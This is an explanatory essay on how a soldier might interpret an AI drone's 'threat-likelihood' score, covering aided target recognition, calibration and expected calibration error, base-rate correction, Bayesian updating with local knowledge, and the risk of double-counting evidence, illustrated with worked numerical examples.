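# Interpreting an AI Threat-Likelihood Score in Reconnaissance

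## What is a soldier being told when a machine reports "59 percent likely hostile"?

A threat-likelihood score is a machine's estimate of the probability that a detected person, group or object is hostile. It belongs to the field of aided target recognition (AiTR), software that detects and labels possible targets in sensor images for a human who decides what to do about them. The US Army's work on AiTR used to focus on vehicles and other ground platforms. Lafontaine reports in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (2025) that Army researchers and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have been developing it since 2019 for small drones that a squad can operate itself.

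*59 Percent Likely Hostile*, a War on the Rocks essay by military pilot Daniel Eichler and data engineer Ronald Thompson, describes a fictional soldier using such a score. They wrote it for a call for ideas from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In their scenario, a reconnaissance soldier marching with his platoon taps "Perform Defensive Scan" on a chest-mounted tablet and sends a pocket-sized drone down the trail. Fifteen minutes later, the tablet vibrates with a warning that three adult males are one kilometre ahead and closing. The application gives them a 59 percent chance of being hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. When the soldier taps the warning, he can choose to investigate further, pass the track (the running record of where the men are) to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike.

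If the men walk at five kilometres an hour, he has about twelve minutes before they arrive if the platoon halts, and about six if it keeps walking towards them. A patrol that meets strangers can also hide, go round them or let them pass, but the on-screen menu doesn't include these options.

Eichler and Thompson expect some soldiers to misread 59 percent as a coin toss and others to consider the matter settled because the figure is well over 50. They compare this with the 2016 US presidential election, when a well-known forecast gave Donald Trump about a 30 percent chance and many people concluded that he could not win. A cancer patient might well see a 30 percent chance of survival as a reason to fight on. The three men in the soldier's case have a 41 percent chance of not being hostile, which is considerably higher than the chance in either example.

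The essay's explanation of the score is slightly ambiguous because it says the group would be "deemed hostile" 59 times out of 100. The soldier needs to know how often such groups are hostile, regardless of what anyone deems them to be. The three men on the trail are either hostile or not, so the figure makes sense as a claim about a large number of similar detections, of which 59 in every 100 turn out to be hostile. It is only as good as its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated thing is true.

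### From a shape on the trail to an enemy

Software goes through several steps to produce such a number, and the early ones are well understood. Clark (2021), in *Object Recognition in Support of SOF Operations*, describes them for SPOTR, a program that the drone maker AeroVironment developed and Clark tested for US special operations forces. The program first detects that an object is present in the camera footage. It then recognises the object as something it has learned to identify, and assigns it to one of Clark's categories (weapon, person or vehicle). After that it follows the object as it moves. From these steps the soldier knows that there are people on the trail, where they are, and perhaps that one of them is carrying a weapon, but not whose side they are on.

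Engineers who combine sensor data also separate recognizing objects from judging threats. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (Preece and Cerutti, 2019) uses a standard scheme, the Joint Directors of Laboratories model, which puts the detection, identification and location of objects on its first two levels and the judging of threats and intent on a third. There are reasons to doubt that the third level is just a harder recognition problem that better cameras and more training pictures will solve.

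*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, gives the example of teaching a program to tell whether a person is carrying a weapon. Developers supply correctly labelled pictures of people who are and people who aren't. Anyone can check those labels by looking at the pictures, but the label "hostile" can't be justified that way because it depends on who the men were. Somebody has to find that out afterwards, from a capture or an ambush, for example, and nobody ever will for many of the groups that drones film on trails.

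The correct reading of an image can depend on where it was taken. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues briefed the Australian officer cadets in their study that civilians in the area carried weapons and that a weapon did not mean its owner was an enemy. Opposing fighters and armed civilians were moving through the same ground, so even a flawless rifle detector would do little to help a soldier tell them apart.

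And intent, unlike a rifle, can change while the drone is watching. The three men may not know that the platoon exists, and they may not have decided whether they will wave, run or open fire when they find out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the software is 95 percent sure the leading man has a rifle, and that in this valley 61 percent of groups led by a man with a rifle are hostile, compared with 21 percent of groups led by a man without one. The score is then 0.95 × 0.61 + 0.05 × 0.21, or 59 percent. If a perfect camera confirmed the rifle, the score would rise only to 61 percent. Almost all the uncertainty is about whether a group led by a man with a rifle is hostile, and a sharper picture of the rifle can't reduce it. A closer look can still help, but only if it reveals something new that distinguishes fighters from everyone else, such as a uniform.

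### What "hostile" leaves open

A soldier could still reasonably ask what event the 59 percent refers to, because "hostile" can mean that the men belong to an enemy force or that they intend to attack. Either can be true without the other. A member of an armed group may be walking home, and a frightened farmer who belongs to no armed group may shoot at a stranger. Of the three inputs in the scenario, location and appearance bear mostly on membership, while activity bears more on intent. The cadets' order for opening fire required a positive identification of hostile intent, so under an order like theirs, a score for membership would not measure what the soldier has to identify.

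The score also covers three men, and Eichler and Thompson don't specify whether it gives the chance that at least one of them is hostile or the chance that all three are. If the software treats the men as independent, each man's own chance is about 26 percent in the first case (1 − 0.743³ ≈ 0.59) and about 84 percent in the second (0.84³ ≈ 0.59). Men who walk together are usually on the same side, which pulls both figures back towards 59, but the gap is wide enough that a designer ought to decide which meaning applies and tell the user.

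The other 41 percent covers every non-hostile possibility, including herders on their way to market, the local police and a lost patrol from the soldier's own army. Soldiers use the term combat identification for telling friend, enemy and civilian apart before a decision to use force, but the score doesn't separate friends from civilians. A strike on any of them would be a disaster, and the soldier would need different means to rule each one out. A radio call might identify the lost patrol in a minute but wouldn't help him identify the herders.

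### Who supplies the missing step

In the essay, the soldier combines the score with his own picture of the ground. If he has information that the software lacks, perhaps that the local fighters dress in a particular way, he sends the drone back for a closer look. Eichler and Thompson describe soldier and software passing the problem back and forth. This is usually called human-machine teaming, and Preece and Cerutti say its purpose is for each party to exploit the other's strengths and compensate for its weaknesses. They list handling large volumes of data and unbiased analysis as machine strengths, and sociocultural awareness and broad background knowledge as human ones. The claim about unbiased analysis is hard to accept, because Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that these programs learn from data that people produced and pick up the biases in it.

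Under that division of labour, the human largely decides whether someone with a rifle is an enemy, because the answer depends on who lives in the valley and how they behave. With the 59 percent score, the machine makes much of that judgement. Preece and Cerutti would at least like information to flow both ways, so that people can tell the software what they know from living in a place, but the tablet in the scenario has no button for that.

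According to Eichler and Thompson, an operator in such a team who gets a suggestion he doesn't understand or agree with will typically either defer to the computer or dismiss its advice out of hand. Psychologists have terms for both faults, though each term covers less than it suggests.

**Automation bias** is following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues divide it into errors of commission and errors of omission. The soldier makes an error of commission if he sees on the video that the men are carrying hoes but calls for the strike anyway because the score is high. He makes an error of omission if he ignores movement on the left flank that he would otherwise have acted on, because the drone reported nothing there.

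**Algorithm aversion** is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as reliable as one's own judgement. For example, a soldier might switch off a good detector because it once misidentified a goat as a man.

A soldier can follow the score without being biased toward the machine, or override it without being averse to it. Whether his decision is sound depends on how good the machine is and what else he could see at the time, and an observer who knows neither can't judge it.

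All of this has to happen, in the essay's words, "in the fog and friction of war". The ideas come from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. Fog now means the uncertainty of information. Clausewitz wrote that action in war takes place in a sort of twilight, which, like fog or moonlight, makes things look larger and stranger than they are. He thought most reports in war were doubtful and many were false, and he told officers to let the law of probability guide them, which is close to what Eichler and Thompson ask of the soldier with the tablet. Friction is his word for the small difficulties that pile up until simple things become hard, which he compared to walking in water. A threat-likelihood score is an attempt to put a figure on some of the fog. The drone, the tablet and the radio link between them add new sources of friction,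 because any of them can fail.

### What soldiers' screens show now

Much of the scenario's equipment already exists. The U.S. Army's *Army Executes Next-Generation Platoon-Level Short Range Reconnaissance Fly-Off* reports that the Army flew competing platoon-level reconnaissance drones against one another in Alabama in June 2026. The AiTR trials that Lafontaine describes are even closer to the scenario. A drone launched on its own, flew to an area, searched it and sent back the targets it detected, which appeared on the map display that soldiers already carry. A squad leader who tried the system liked being able to choose which target to nominate for engagement. As of August 2025, the Army had not fielded AiTR. In 2026, ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reported that the developers had tried the software with an operational unit and were still planning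 a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

Some commercial software has reached soldiers sooner. The Independent's *The Army's adding AI to soldiers' phones and laptops*, citing a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, describes a $98.9 million contract for a TurbineOne application that the Army was distributing to one unit at a time. The soldier chooses what the application looks for, such as drones in the sky or tanks with a particular weapon, and it alerts him to changes as he moves, without a cloud connection.

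These aids mostly show a soldier a mark and a word. SPOTR draws a green box around a potential threat. Athena AI, the commercial system on which the Australian study modelled its labels, belongs to a class of tools that write a category such as "person" or "vehicle" on the image. Object detectors generally compute a confidence value for every label and show only the labels above a cut-off. Clark explains that an operator can adjust this setting to make the software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer objects but marks more things that aren't there. Some displays print the confidence value next to the box. "Rifle, 87 percent" expresses confidence in the label "rifle", but a tired soldier could easily mistake it for the chance that the person holding the rifle is an enemy.

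Ranked alerts go a little further because they involve a judgement about threat. *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* (Ferraris, 2020) describes an Army project in which drones and ground vehicles locate and classify possible threats, and a decision aid recommends an order of priority to soldiers. *AI warfare is here* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Maven system did something similar at the African Lion exercise in Morocco, for commanders in an operations centre hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. A human approved the target in the drill that CBS News recounts. A ranking tells the soldier which group to look at first, but the group at the top could still be more likely harmless than not.

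The U.S. Army's *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* describes a planning tool that matches strike drones to threats using, among other things, a probability of kill, which is the chance that a weapon destroys what it is aimed at. The tool uses this probability after somebody has decided that the thing is a target.

None of these accounts describes a percentage for hostility. Such a display may still exist, since armies don't publish everything they build, and a developer could add one to an existing detector without much trouble. On the public record, the small drone, the unaided search, the alert on the soldier's device and the choice of a target from the screen are all real, at least in trials, but a system that infers the men's intent from camera images and gives it a percentage is still hypothetical.

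## When does 59 percent mean 59 percent?

A threat-likelihood score is calibrated if P(hostile | score = s) = s for every value s the software can produce, where the left-hand side is the share of groups with score s that are hostile. To check the soldier's 59 percent by counting, someone would have to take 100 groups with that score, find out which were hostile, and see whether there were about 59.

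Even with a perfectly calibrated score, chance could easily produce 52 hostile groups in one hundred and 66 in the next. Only a result below about 49 or above about 69 would be suspicious. Estimating the true share to within three percentage points takes roughly a thousand groups with the same score. No platoon will meet that many, so a soldier can't learn from his own patrols whether his software is calibrated. A single ambush by a group with a score of 20 percent doesn't prove that the software is miscalibrated, either.

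Counting how often the software "deems" such groups hostile, as the War on the Rocks essay puts it, cannot replace this check. The software would deem all 100 groups hostile with a cut-off of 50 percent and none with a cut-off of 60 percent, regardless of who the men are.

A calibrated score can still be useless. Suppose 59 percent of the groups in a valley are hostile, and a program gives every group a score of 59 percent without using the video. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives an ambush party and a wedding party the same score. It lacks discrimination, the ability to tell hostile groups from harmless ones. A second program could have the opposite fault. If it gave every hostile group 59 percent and every harmless group 58 percent, it would separate them perfectly, but a soldier who took either score at face value would be badly misled. The usual measure of discrimination, AUROC,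 is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile group scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The first program has an AUROC of 0.5, and the second has an AUROC of 1.

### From raw output to percentage

The last layer of a neural network produces a number for each label, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. When there are two possibilities, the software turns the logit z into a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 becomes 50 percent, 0.364 becomes 59 percent and 3 becomes 95 percent. When there are more labels, a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 100 percent.

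Neither formula guarantees calibration. Training rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the correct label of each training picture. A large network can keep raising its logits long after it labels nearly all of those pictures correctly, and it will then make more mistakes on new pictures than its percentages imply.

To measure the mismatch, engineers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. A reliability diagram plots that share against the average confidence. Points on the diagonal mean good calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. *TimeSpot* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models (software that takes in both images and text) can tell where and when a scene was photographed, gives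 the standard formula:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of that bin's predictions that were correct, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. For a threat-likelihood score, acc becomes the share of groups in the bin that were hostile, and conf becomes their average score. An invented example with 1,000 groups shows the calculation.

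| Average score in the bin | Groups | Share really hostile | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 5% | 5 points | 0.030 |
| 40% | 300 | 30% | 10 points | 0.030 |
| 80% | 100 | 59% | 21 points | 0.021 |

The ECE is 0.081, an average error of about 8 points. This understates the error for the groups that a soldier might consider shooting at. Those groups are in the last row, where the score is 21 points too high, but they make up only a tenth of the sample, so they have little effect on the average.

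An average calibration error can also hide a bias towards one answer. *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 13,077 yes-or-no cases about the common ground between two people in a dialogue. When the model could see both people's maps, its ECE was 0.17 overall, 0.09 where the right answer was yes and 0.40 where it was no. Part of that difference comes from splitting the cases by the right answer, because even a perfectly calibrated 59 percent is 41 points too low for every group that turns out to be hostile and 59 points too high for every group that doesn't. Still, a threat detector strongly biased towards "hostile" would make most of its mistakes about harmless people, and the overall ECE wouldn't show this.

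The best-known repair is temperature scaling. A developer divides every logit by a number T, chosen so that the percentages best fit the observed frequencies in labelled pictures held out from training. For example, a logit of 1 gives 73 percent, but dividing it by a T of 2.75 gives 59 percent. Temperature scaling doesn't change how groups rank, so discrimination stays the same, and it can't move a score across 50 percent. Platt scaling can move a score across 50 percent because it adds a constant to the logit as well as rescaling it. Isotonic regression is more flexible and maps scores to observed frequencies with a step function that never falls as the score rises.

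*Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested two object detectors on whether a region of an image was empty and found a calibration error of 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.54 and Platt scaling to 0.002, but only for regions of the size on which the researchers had fitted the correction. At other sizes, the error returned to roughly its original level. The paper attributes the poor calibration to detectors giving probabilities for the boxes they draw and none for the places where they draw nothing. So a soldier can't tell from a screen with no boxes whether his left flank is clear.

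### Drone images and unfamiliar ground

*Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) measures calibration on images much like those from the soldier's drone. The images come from HIT-UAV, a public collection of infrared pictures taken by drones flying 60 to 130 metres up, in which a typical pedestrian is 12 pixels wide and 19 high. Before any correction, the detector's calibration error was between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how clearly people stood out from the background. Adding a standard calibration term to the training increased the error, from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out least.

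The problem was the definition of a correct detection. The standard term counts a detection as correct if the software's box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. If the box is two pixels off horizontally and one pixel off vertically, the overlap is still about 0.87 for a target of 32 by 96 pixels, but only 0.30 for a person of 4 by 12 pixels. Training then treats the detection of the person as a mistake and lowers its confidence, even though the box is on the person.

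Zhang and Su replaced the overlap with a measure based on distance, which treats a small error in a box's position the same way whatever the size of the target. Calibration error was lower than with the standard term at all three levels of contrast, and detection accuracy hardly changed. They computed calibration error with their own definition of correctness, which could favour the new method, but a separate check of the distance between the boxes' centres and the true centres also favoured it. The result depended on what the engineers counted as correct, even though the question was only whether a box was on a man.

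Calibration often breaks when the images in use differ from those in training, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors. Confidence may become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the object's type, its size and the region. Temperature scaling doesn't solve this, because it assumes labelled examples from the same kind of setting. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) give the example of a program that learned to find flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It might well fail in Russia or Germany, because the landscapes look so different. A change of background alone can also affect confidence, as Zhang and Su found when they swapped the background behind a person and kept the person's pixels fixed.

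*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment on foggy street scenes in which isotonic regression improved calibration while the detector still got worse at locating objects. It also describes a detector that mostly failed on unfamiliar road images by missing objects. Recalibration might therefore give the soldier more accurate percentages for the people the drone finds in fog, but it wouldn't help the drone find the people it misses.

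Some methods can recalibrate software for a new place without any labels from there, but *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) finds that existing ones overestimate how accurate the software will be. Bad conditions don't always ruin calibration, though. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) found that EDC, a method for combining optical with radar images, kept confidence close to accuracy in overhead images with cloud cover. A targeting algorithm can give confident and wrong outputs in a new environment, but *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is too strong in warning that it will, since the survey also describes underconfidence.

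A developer might instead show the video to a vision-language model and ask it for a hostility judgement and its confidence. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most such models overstated their confidence, although OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reported the worst figure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average confidence of 99.9 percent but got 55.6 percent right. The paper cautions that its way of computing confidence from very short answers may have caused part of this gap.

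Training can improve these numbers without fixing the underlying fault. *VL-Calibration* (2026) presents one such training method and, from an analysis of 1,000 hand-picked answers, attributes confident mistakes mainly to visual details that the model misperceived or made up. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested the method and found that it lowered ECE but didn't tie the stated confidence more closely to the model's own description of the picture, and on some tests it weakened that tie. The extreme case is the program that gives every group in the valley 59 percent.

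These measurements all concern naming or locating things or answering questions about pictures, and none tests whether a hostility score is calibrated.

### Hit rate and predictive value

If a detector "catches 90 percent of hostile groups", its hit rate is 90 percent. A soldier can easily mistake this for its predictive value, which is the chance that a flagged group is hostile. Suppose the detector also flags 10 percent of harmless groups, and that 50 of the 1,000 groups in the area, or 5 percent, are hostile. It flags 45 of the 50 hostile groups and 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of its 140 alarms, 45 are true, so its predictive value is 32 percent.

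So about two in three alarms are false, even though many people would call this detector 90 percent accurate. It is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a group, since only five of the 860 unflagged groups, or 0.6 percent, are hostile.

If half of the 1,000 groups were hostile, the same detector, with the same 90 percent hit rate, would raise 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so its predictive value would be 90 percent. An alarm from it would mean "59 percent likely hostile" only where about 14 percent of groups are hostile.

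Unlike a hit rate, a calibrated score of 59 percent means that 59 percent of the groups given that score are hostile. The soldier can use the score as it is if the area resembles the one where the developers calibrated it. Otherwise, someone has to correct it for the local base rate.

### Chance, ignorance and people who aren't on the list

Some uncertainty would remain no matter how much data the developers collected. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a coin. After enough flips, an observer can be almost certain that the chance of heads is 50 percent and still not know how the next flip will land. Whether three men will open fire on meeting a platoon may be partly unpredictable in the same way.

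Other uncertainty comes from the limits of what the software has learned. One program might produce 59 percent because it has records of 1,000 very similar groups, of which 590 were hostile. Another might produce it from a handful of groups that resemble these men only slightly, and a few more examples could shift it to 30 or 80. The tablet would show the same figure in both cases. The soldier can usually learn more before he acts, and new information is likely to move the second program's score much further than the first's. If he had to act at once, the difference might not affect his choice.

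The software may also encounter kinds of people who were absent from its training data. Suppose it was trained only on fighters and herders, and the three men are surveyors carrying tripods on their shoulders. They fit both descriptions badly, with a match of 0.0059 for fighters and 0.0041 for herders. If the software treats the two groups as equally common beforehand and makes their probabilities add up to 100 percent, it reports 59 percent for fighters, and the screen doesn't show that neither description fits.

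Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, proposes a way for identification software to assign some belief to possibilities that aren't on its list. He explains it with a well-known puzzle in which one doctor thinks a patient's headaches are 99 percent likely to come from a migraine and 1 percent from a stroke, while another thinks they are 99 percent likely to come from allergies and 1 percent from a stroke. Under the usual rules for combining evidence, the patient is certainly having a stroke, which both doctors thought very unlikely. Farrell's method assigns 0.01 percent to a stroke and 99.99 percent to something neither doctor considered.

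The usual answer follows correctly from what the doctors said. Each ruled out the other's favourite explanation, and if both were right about that, only the stroke is left. Farrell's method is an improvement when there is good reason to doubt the list, as there surely is with strangers on a trail. But to reach a decision, it converts beliefs back into ordinary probabilities with a formula that leaves out the belief it had set aside, and in the doctors' case that again gives a 100 percent chance of a stroke. A soldier would benefit only if his screen also showed how much belief the software had set aside.

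### Finding out who the men were

An army never learns whether many of the groups it sees on trails were threats, so it can't check those percentages the way weather forecasters check theirs against the next day's weather. Drawing on an earlier review, Probasco and colleagues report that few tactical or operational combat models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated.

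Having some records may not help much, because the groups an army manages to identify are not a random sample. Suppose the software gives 1,000 groups a score of 59 percent, and 420 of them are hostile. The army later identifies half of the hostile groups, because they attack or because soldiers capture them, but only a quarter of the 580 harmless ones, most of which go home. Its records then contain 210 hostile groups and 145 harmless ones, so 59 percent of the recorded groups are hostile. The score looks calibrated, although only 42 percent of all the groups given that score are hostile.

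An analyst who had those records and assumed nothing about the other 645 groups could say only that the true share was between 21 percent, if none of them was hostile, and about 86 percent, if all of them were. Records can also understate the share of hostile groups, because fighters who spot the drone and slip away leave no record, while farmers are easy to find and question.

The platoon's actions can also affect the label. If a unit records everyone it kills in a strike as an enemy, each strike will seem to confirm the score that prompted it. If a frightened man shoots at soldiers because they have surrounded his house, the army may record him as a hostile whom the software correctly identified. And a true label can end up on the wrong people. Farrell describes an enemy and a civilian whose tracks cross, so that the software can no longer distinguish them. If the three men pass through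 a busy market, whatever the army learns later about "the group from the trail" may concern somebody else.

Developers could instead ask analysts to watch the videos and label the groups. Labels from several analysts are better than labels from one, and *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses labels from multiple people to calibrate detectors. But analysts watching the same video can all make the same mistake about who the men are. A score calibrated to their labels would predict how often analysts call such groups hostile, so "deemed hostile" would describe it accurately.

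Exercises avoid the problem because the organisers know which role players are the enemy. But the organisers also decide how many enemies there are and how they behave, so good calibration in an exercise may not carry over to real reconnaissance. A better test would follow up a random sample of groups, whatever their scores. Soldiers would then have to stop and question many people who had given no cause for suspicion, in places where such encounters are dangerous for both sides.

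## How should local knowledge change the score?

Local knowledge is what the soldier knows about the place, the people and the situation that the machine did not use. Suppose the score is well calibrated for this valley, and he remembers that it is market day in the town at the end of the trail. Farmers use the trail heavily on market mornings, so three men heading for town should worry him less than they would have the day before.

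Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It is easiest to use with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A score of 59 percent is odds of 0.59 / 0.41, or 1.44 to 1. The rule is then a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the group is hostile than if it is not. Suppose that among groups with a score of 59 percent, 10 percent of the hostile ones and 40 percent of the harmless ones come on market mornings. The ratio is 10/40, or a quarter, and multiplying the odds by it lowers them from 1.44 to 0.36. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of 26 percent.

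Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 groups with that score, 590 are hostile and 410 are harmless. On market mornings, 59 of the hostile groups and 164 of the harmless ones are on the trail, so 26 percent of those groups are hostile. At all other times, there are 531 hostile groups and 246 harmless ones, so 68 percent are hostile. The software's score is right for the 1,000 groups as a whole, but a soldier who knows the market days can make a better estimate on any given day. He should also raise the score when it isn't a market morning, which is easy to forget because nothing reminds him to do it.

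Other cues suggest danger. For example, the villagers who usually work on the terraces beside the trail might stay indoors if they had heard about an ambush. If their absence is four times as likely when the approaching group is hostile as when it is not, noticing it raises the odds that the group is hostile to 5.76 to 1, or 85 percent.

### Correcting for the base rate

Local knowledge can also include how common hostile groups are. "Biases in Estimating Probabilities", a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), gives an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter strafes an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight, and the pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. In tests with equal numbers of Cambodian and Vietnamese fighters, he identified 80 percent correctly. But 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese. In 100 such encounters, he would recognise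 12 of the 15 Cambodian fighters and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian. Only 12 of his 29 Cambodian identifications, or 41 percent, would be correct, so the attacker is 59 percent likely to be Vietnamese.

The soldier's score needs the same correction if its developers calibrated it somewhere with a different base rate. Suppose half the groups in their training data were hostile. The odds before the video were then 1 to 1, so the whole factor of 1.44 came from the video. If only 1 group in 20 is hostile in this valley, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the video raises them to 1.44 / 19, or 0.076, which is a probability of 7 percent. The same evidence raised the chance from 50 to 59 percent in the training data but raises it only from 5 to 7 percent here. A group in this valley would need an uncorrected score of 96 percent to actually have a 59 percent chance of being hostile.

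*Shift Happens* (2021) gives the correction for any number of labels. The software multiplies each label's old probability by the ratio of its new base rate to its old one, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. For the three men, "hostile" gets 0.59 × 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.059 and "harmless" gets 0.41 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.779, so the corrected probability of "hostile" is 7 percent. Doctors face the same problem during a disease outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to different diagnoses, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) points out. Even a program that was well calibrated in the old place needs a correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) shows this with a program that makes the best possible use of its evidence.

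The correction assumes that hostile groups here look and act like the hostile groups in the training data, and harmless groups like the harmless ones. If the developers collected their videos where only fighters carried rifles, but herders here carry rifles to protect against wolves, the factor of 1.44 is wrong, and changing the base rate will not correct it.

The base rate can also fall without making the score wrong. In the invented valley of the rifle example, 61 percent of groups led by a man with a rifle were hostile, as were 21 percent of other groups. If half of all groups had a rifleman in front, the base rate would be 41 percent. In a neighbouring valley where those two rates are the same but only a tenth of groups have a rifleman in front, the base rate would be 25 percent. A score of 61 percent for a group led by a rifleman would still be right there, and a soldier who adjusted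 it for the lower base rate would wrongly get 43 percent. *Shift Happens* calls this covariate shift. Before correcting a score, the soldier therefore needs to know whether there are fewer fighters among people who look the same as before, or whether fewer people look like fighters.

Somebody also has to supply the local base rate. Intelligence staff might estimate it, but software can sometimes calculate it without anyone confirming which groups were hostile. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, describe a family of methods that start from a detector's known error rates. For example, if a detector flags 90 percent of hostile groups and 10 percent of harmless ones, and it flags 140 of 1,000 groups in the valley, the base rate b must satisfy 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.14, which makes it 5 percent. However, a small change in the error rates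 can change this estimate a lot. If harmless people in the valley look a little more like fighters, so that the detector flags 13 percent of harmless groups, the same 140 flags imply a base rate of only 1.3 percent.

Zhang and his co-authors' method starts with the cases the software is most confident about and uses the mix of labels among them to correct the less certain ones, one at a time. It beat the leading alternative on small pictures of objects and on handwritten digits. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) deals with base rates that change while the software is in use, as they would if fighters came through the valley only in summer. All these methods need many sightings, which a brigade might collect but a platoon won't. Zhang and his co-authors also warn that correcting scores that were poor to begin with can't be justified.

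Real base rates can be far below 1 in 20. Keller and Katsikopoulos, in *On the role of psychological heuristics in operational research*, analysed 1,060 reports of vehicles approaching NATO-led troops in Afghanistan between 2004 and 2009. Seven of the vehicles carried suicide attackers. The share among all vehicles is hard to know because the reports omit drivers whom soldiers let pass after a shout or a wave, and any attackers deterred by the sight of the troops. If groups on the trail were hostile as rarely as the reported vehicles, the evidence behind the soldier's score would put the chance that a group is hostile at about 1 percent.

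### Counting the same evidence twice

All these calculations go wrong if the soldier adds information the software has already used. The War on the Rocks essay's example of local knowledge, the style of clothing local fighters wear, can easily lead to this mistake because the score already reflects the men's appearance.

Suppose the software would have scored the men at 26 percent without looking at their clothes, and that their style of dress is four times as common among hostile groups as among others. Including the clothes raised the odds from 0.36 to 1.44, and the score to 59 percent. If the soldier then notices the same clothes and multiplies the odds by four again, he gets 85 percent. He has no more evidence than the software had, so the extra 26 points come only from counting the clothes twice.

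To avoid this, he has to calculate the likelihood ratio among groups with the same score. If the software has used clothing properly, 59 percent of the groups it scores at 59 percent are hostile, whether or not they wear the local style. The ratio is then 1, and the score should stay at 59 percent. If the software has used clothing only crudely, the style might appear in 60 percent of the hostile groups with that score and 50 percent of the harmless ones. The ratio is then 1.2, and the score should rise to 63 percent. He may raise the score to 85 percent only if the software did not use clothing at all.

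The soldier needs to know in some detail which inputs the score used. "Appearance" could mean that the software recognises army uniforms but has never seen the way men in this valley tie their headscarves. It would be useful to know whether the score would have been different if the men had dressed differently, and the developers could test that by changing only the clothes in a video. A soldier who can't find out should assume that the right answer is probably between 59 and 85 percent.

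Counting location twice can also make the estimate too low. If the software already accounts for the fact that only 1 group in 20 in this valley is hostile, the 59 percent needs no correction. A soldier who divides the odds by 19 anyway will put the chance that the men are hostile at 7 percent instead of 59 percent.

His own cues can overlap too. Empty terraces are alarming on an ordinary morning, but on a market morning everybody has gone to town. If he multiplies the odds by a quarter for the market and by four for the terraces, he is back at 59 percent. But the terraces would be empty that morning whoever was on the trail, so their emptiness is not evidence either way, and he should stay at 26 percent.

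NATO's engineers met this problem when they tried to combine reports about aircraft from many radars and other sources. *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, a paper by Stroscher and Schneider for a NATO symposium in 2000, describes the alliance's draft procedure. Each source supplies only how probable its output would be for each kind of target. The software multiplies these probabilities, assuming that the sources err independently, and then applies the local mix of friendly, enemy and neutral forces once. A separate table sets out how serious a wrong decision would be. A tablet built this way would show "video evidence 1.44 to 1" and "assumed base rate 1 in 2" separately. The soldier could then replace the base rate without changing the evidence figure, although he would still need to know what the evidence included.

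### Rumours, stereotypes and old reports

Much of what a soldier believes about a valley may be false. Suppose a villager tells him that the three men are fighters. An honest, well-informed villager would say this about 80 percent of hostile groups and 20 percent of harmless ones, so his word would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the score from 59 to 85 percent. But suppose the soldier thinks it equally likely that the villager says whatever suits him and would call half of all groups fighters, whoever they were. Averaging the two possibilities gives 65 percent for hostile groups and 35 percent for harmless ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.86 and the score to 73 percent. As a quicker approximation, a source he half trusts should move the score about halfway from 59 to 85.

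Whether a villager looked honest shouldn't carry much weight. The National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010) notes that soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan often had to judge whether a local person was telling the truth about an impending attack, and that most people detect lies little better than chance. A second villager with the same story adds evidence only if he didn't get it from the first. If an informer shelters fighters and denounces their rivals, his accusation is a reason to lower the score.

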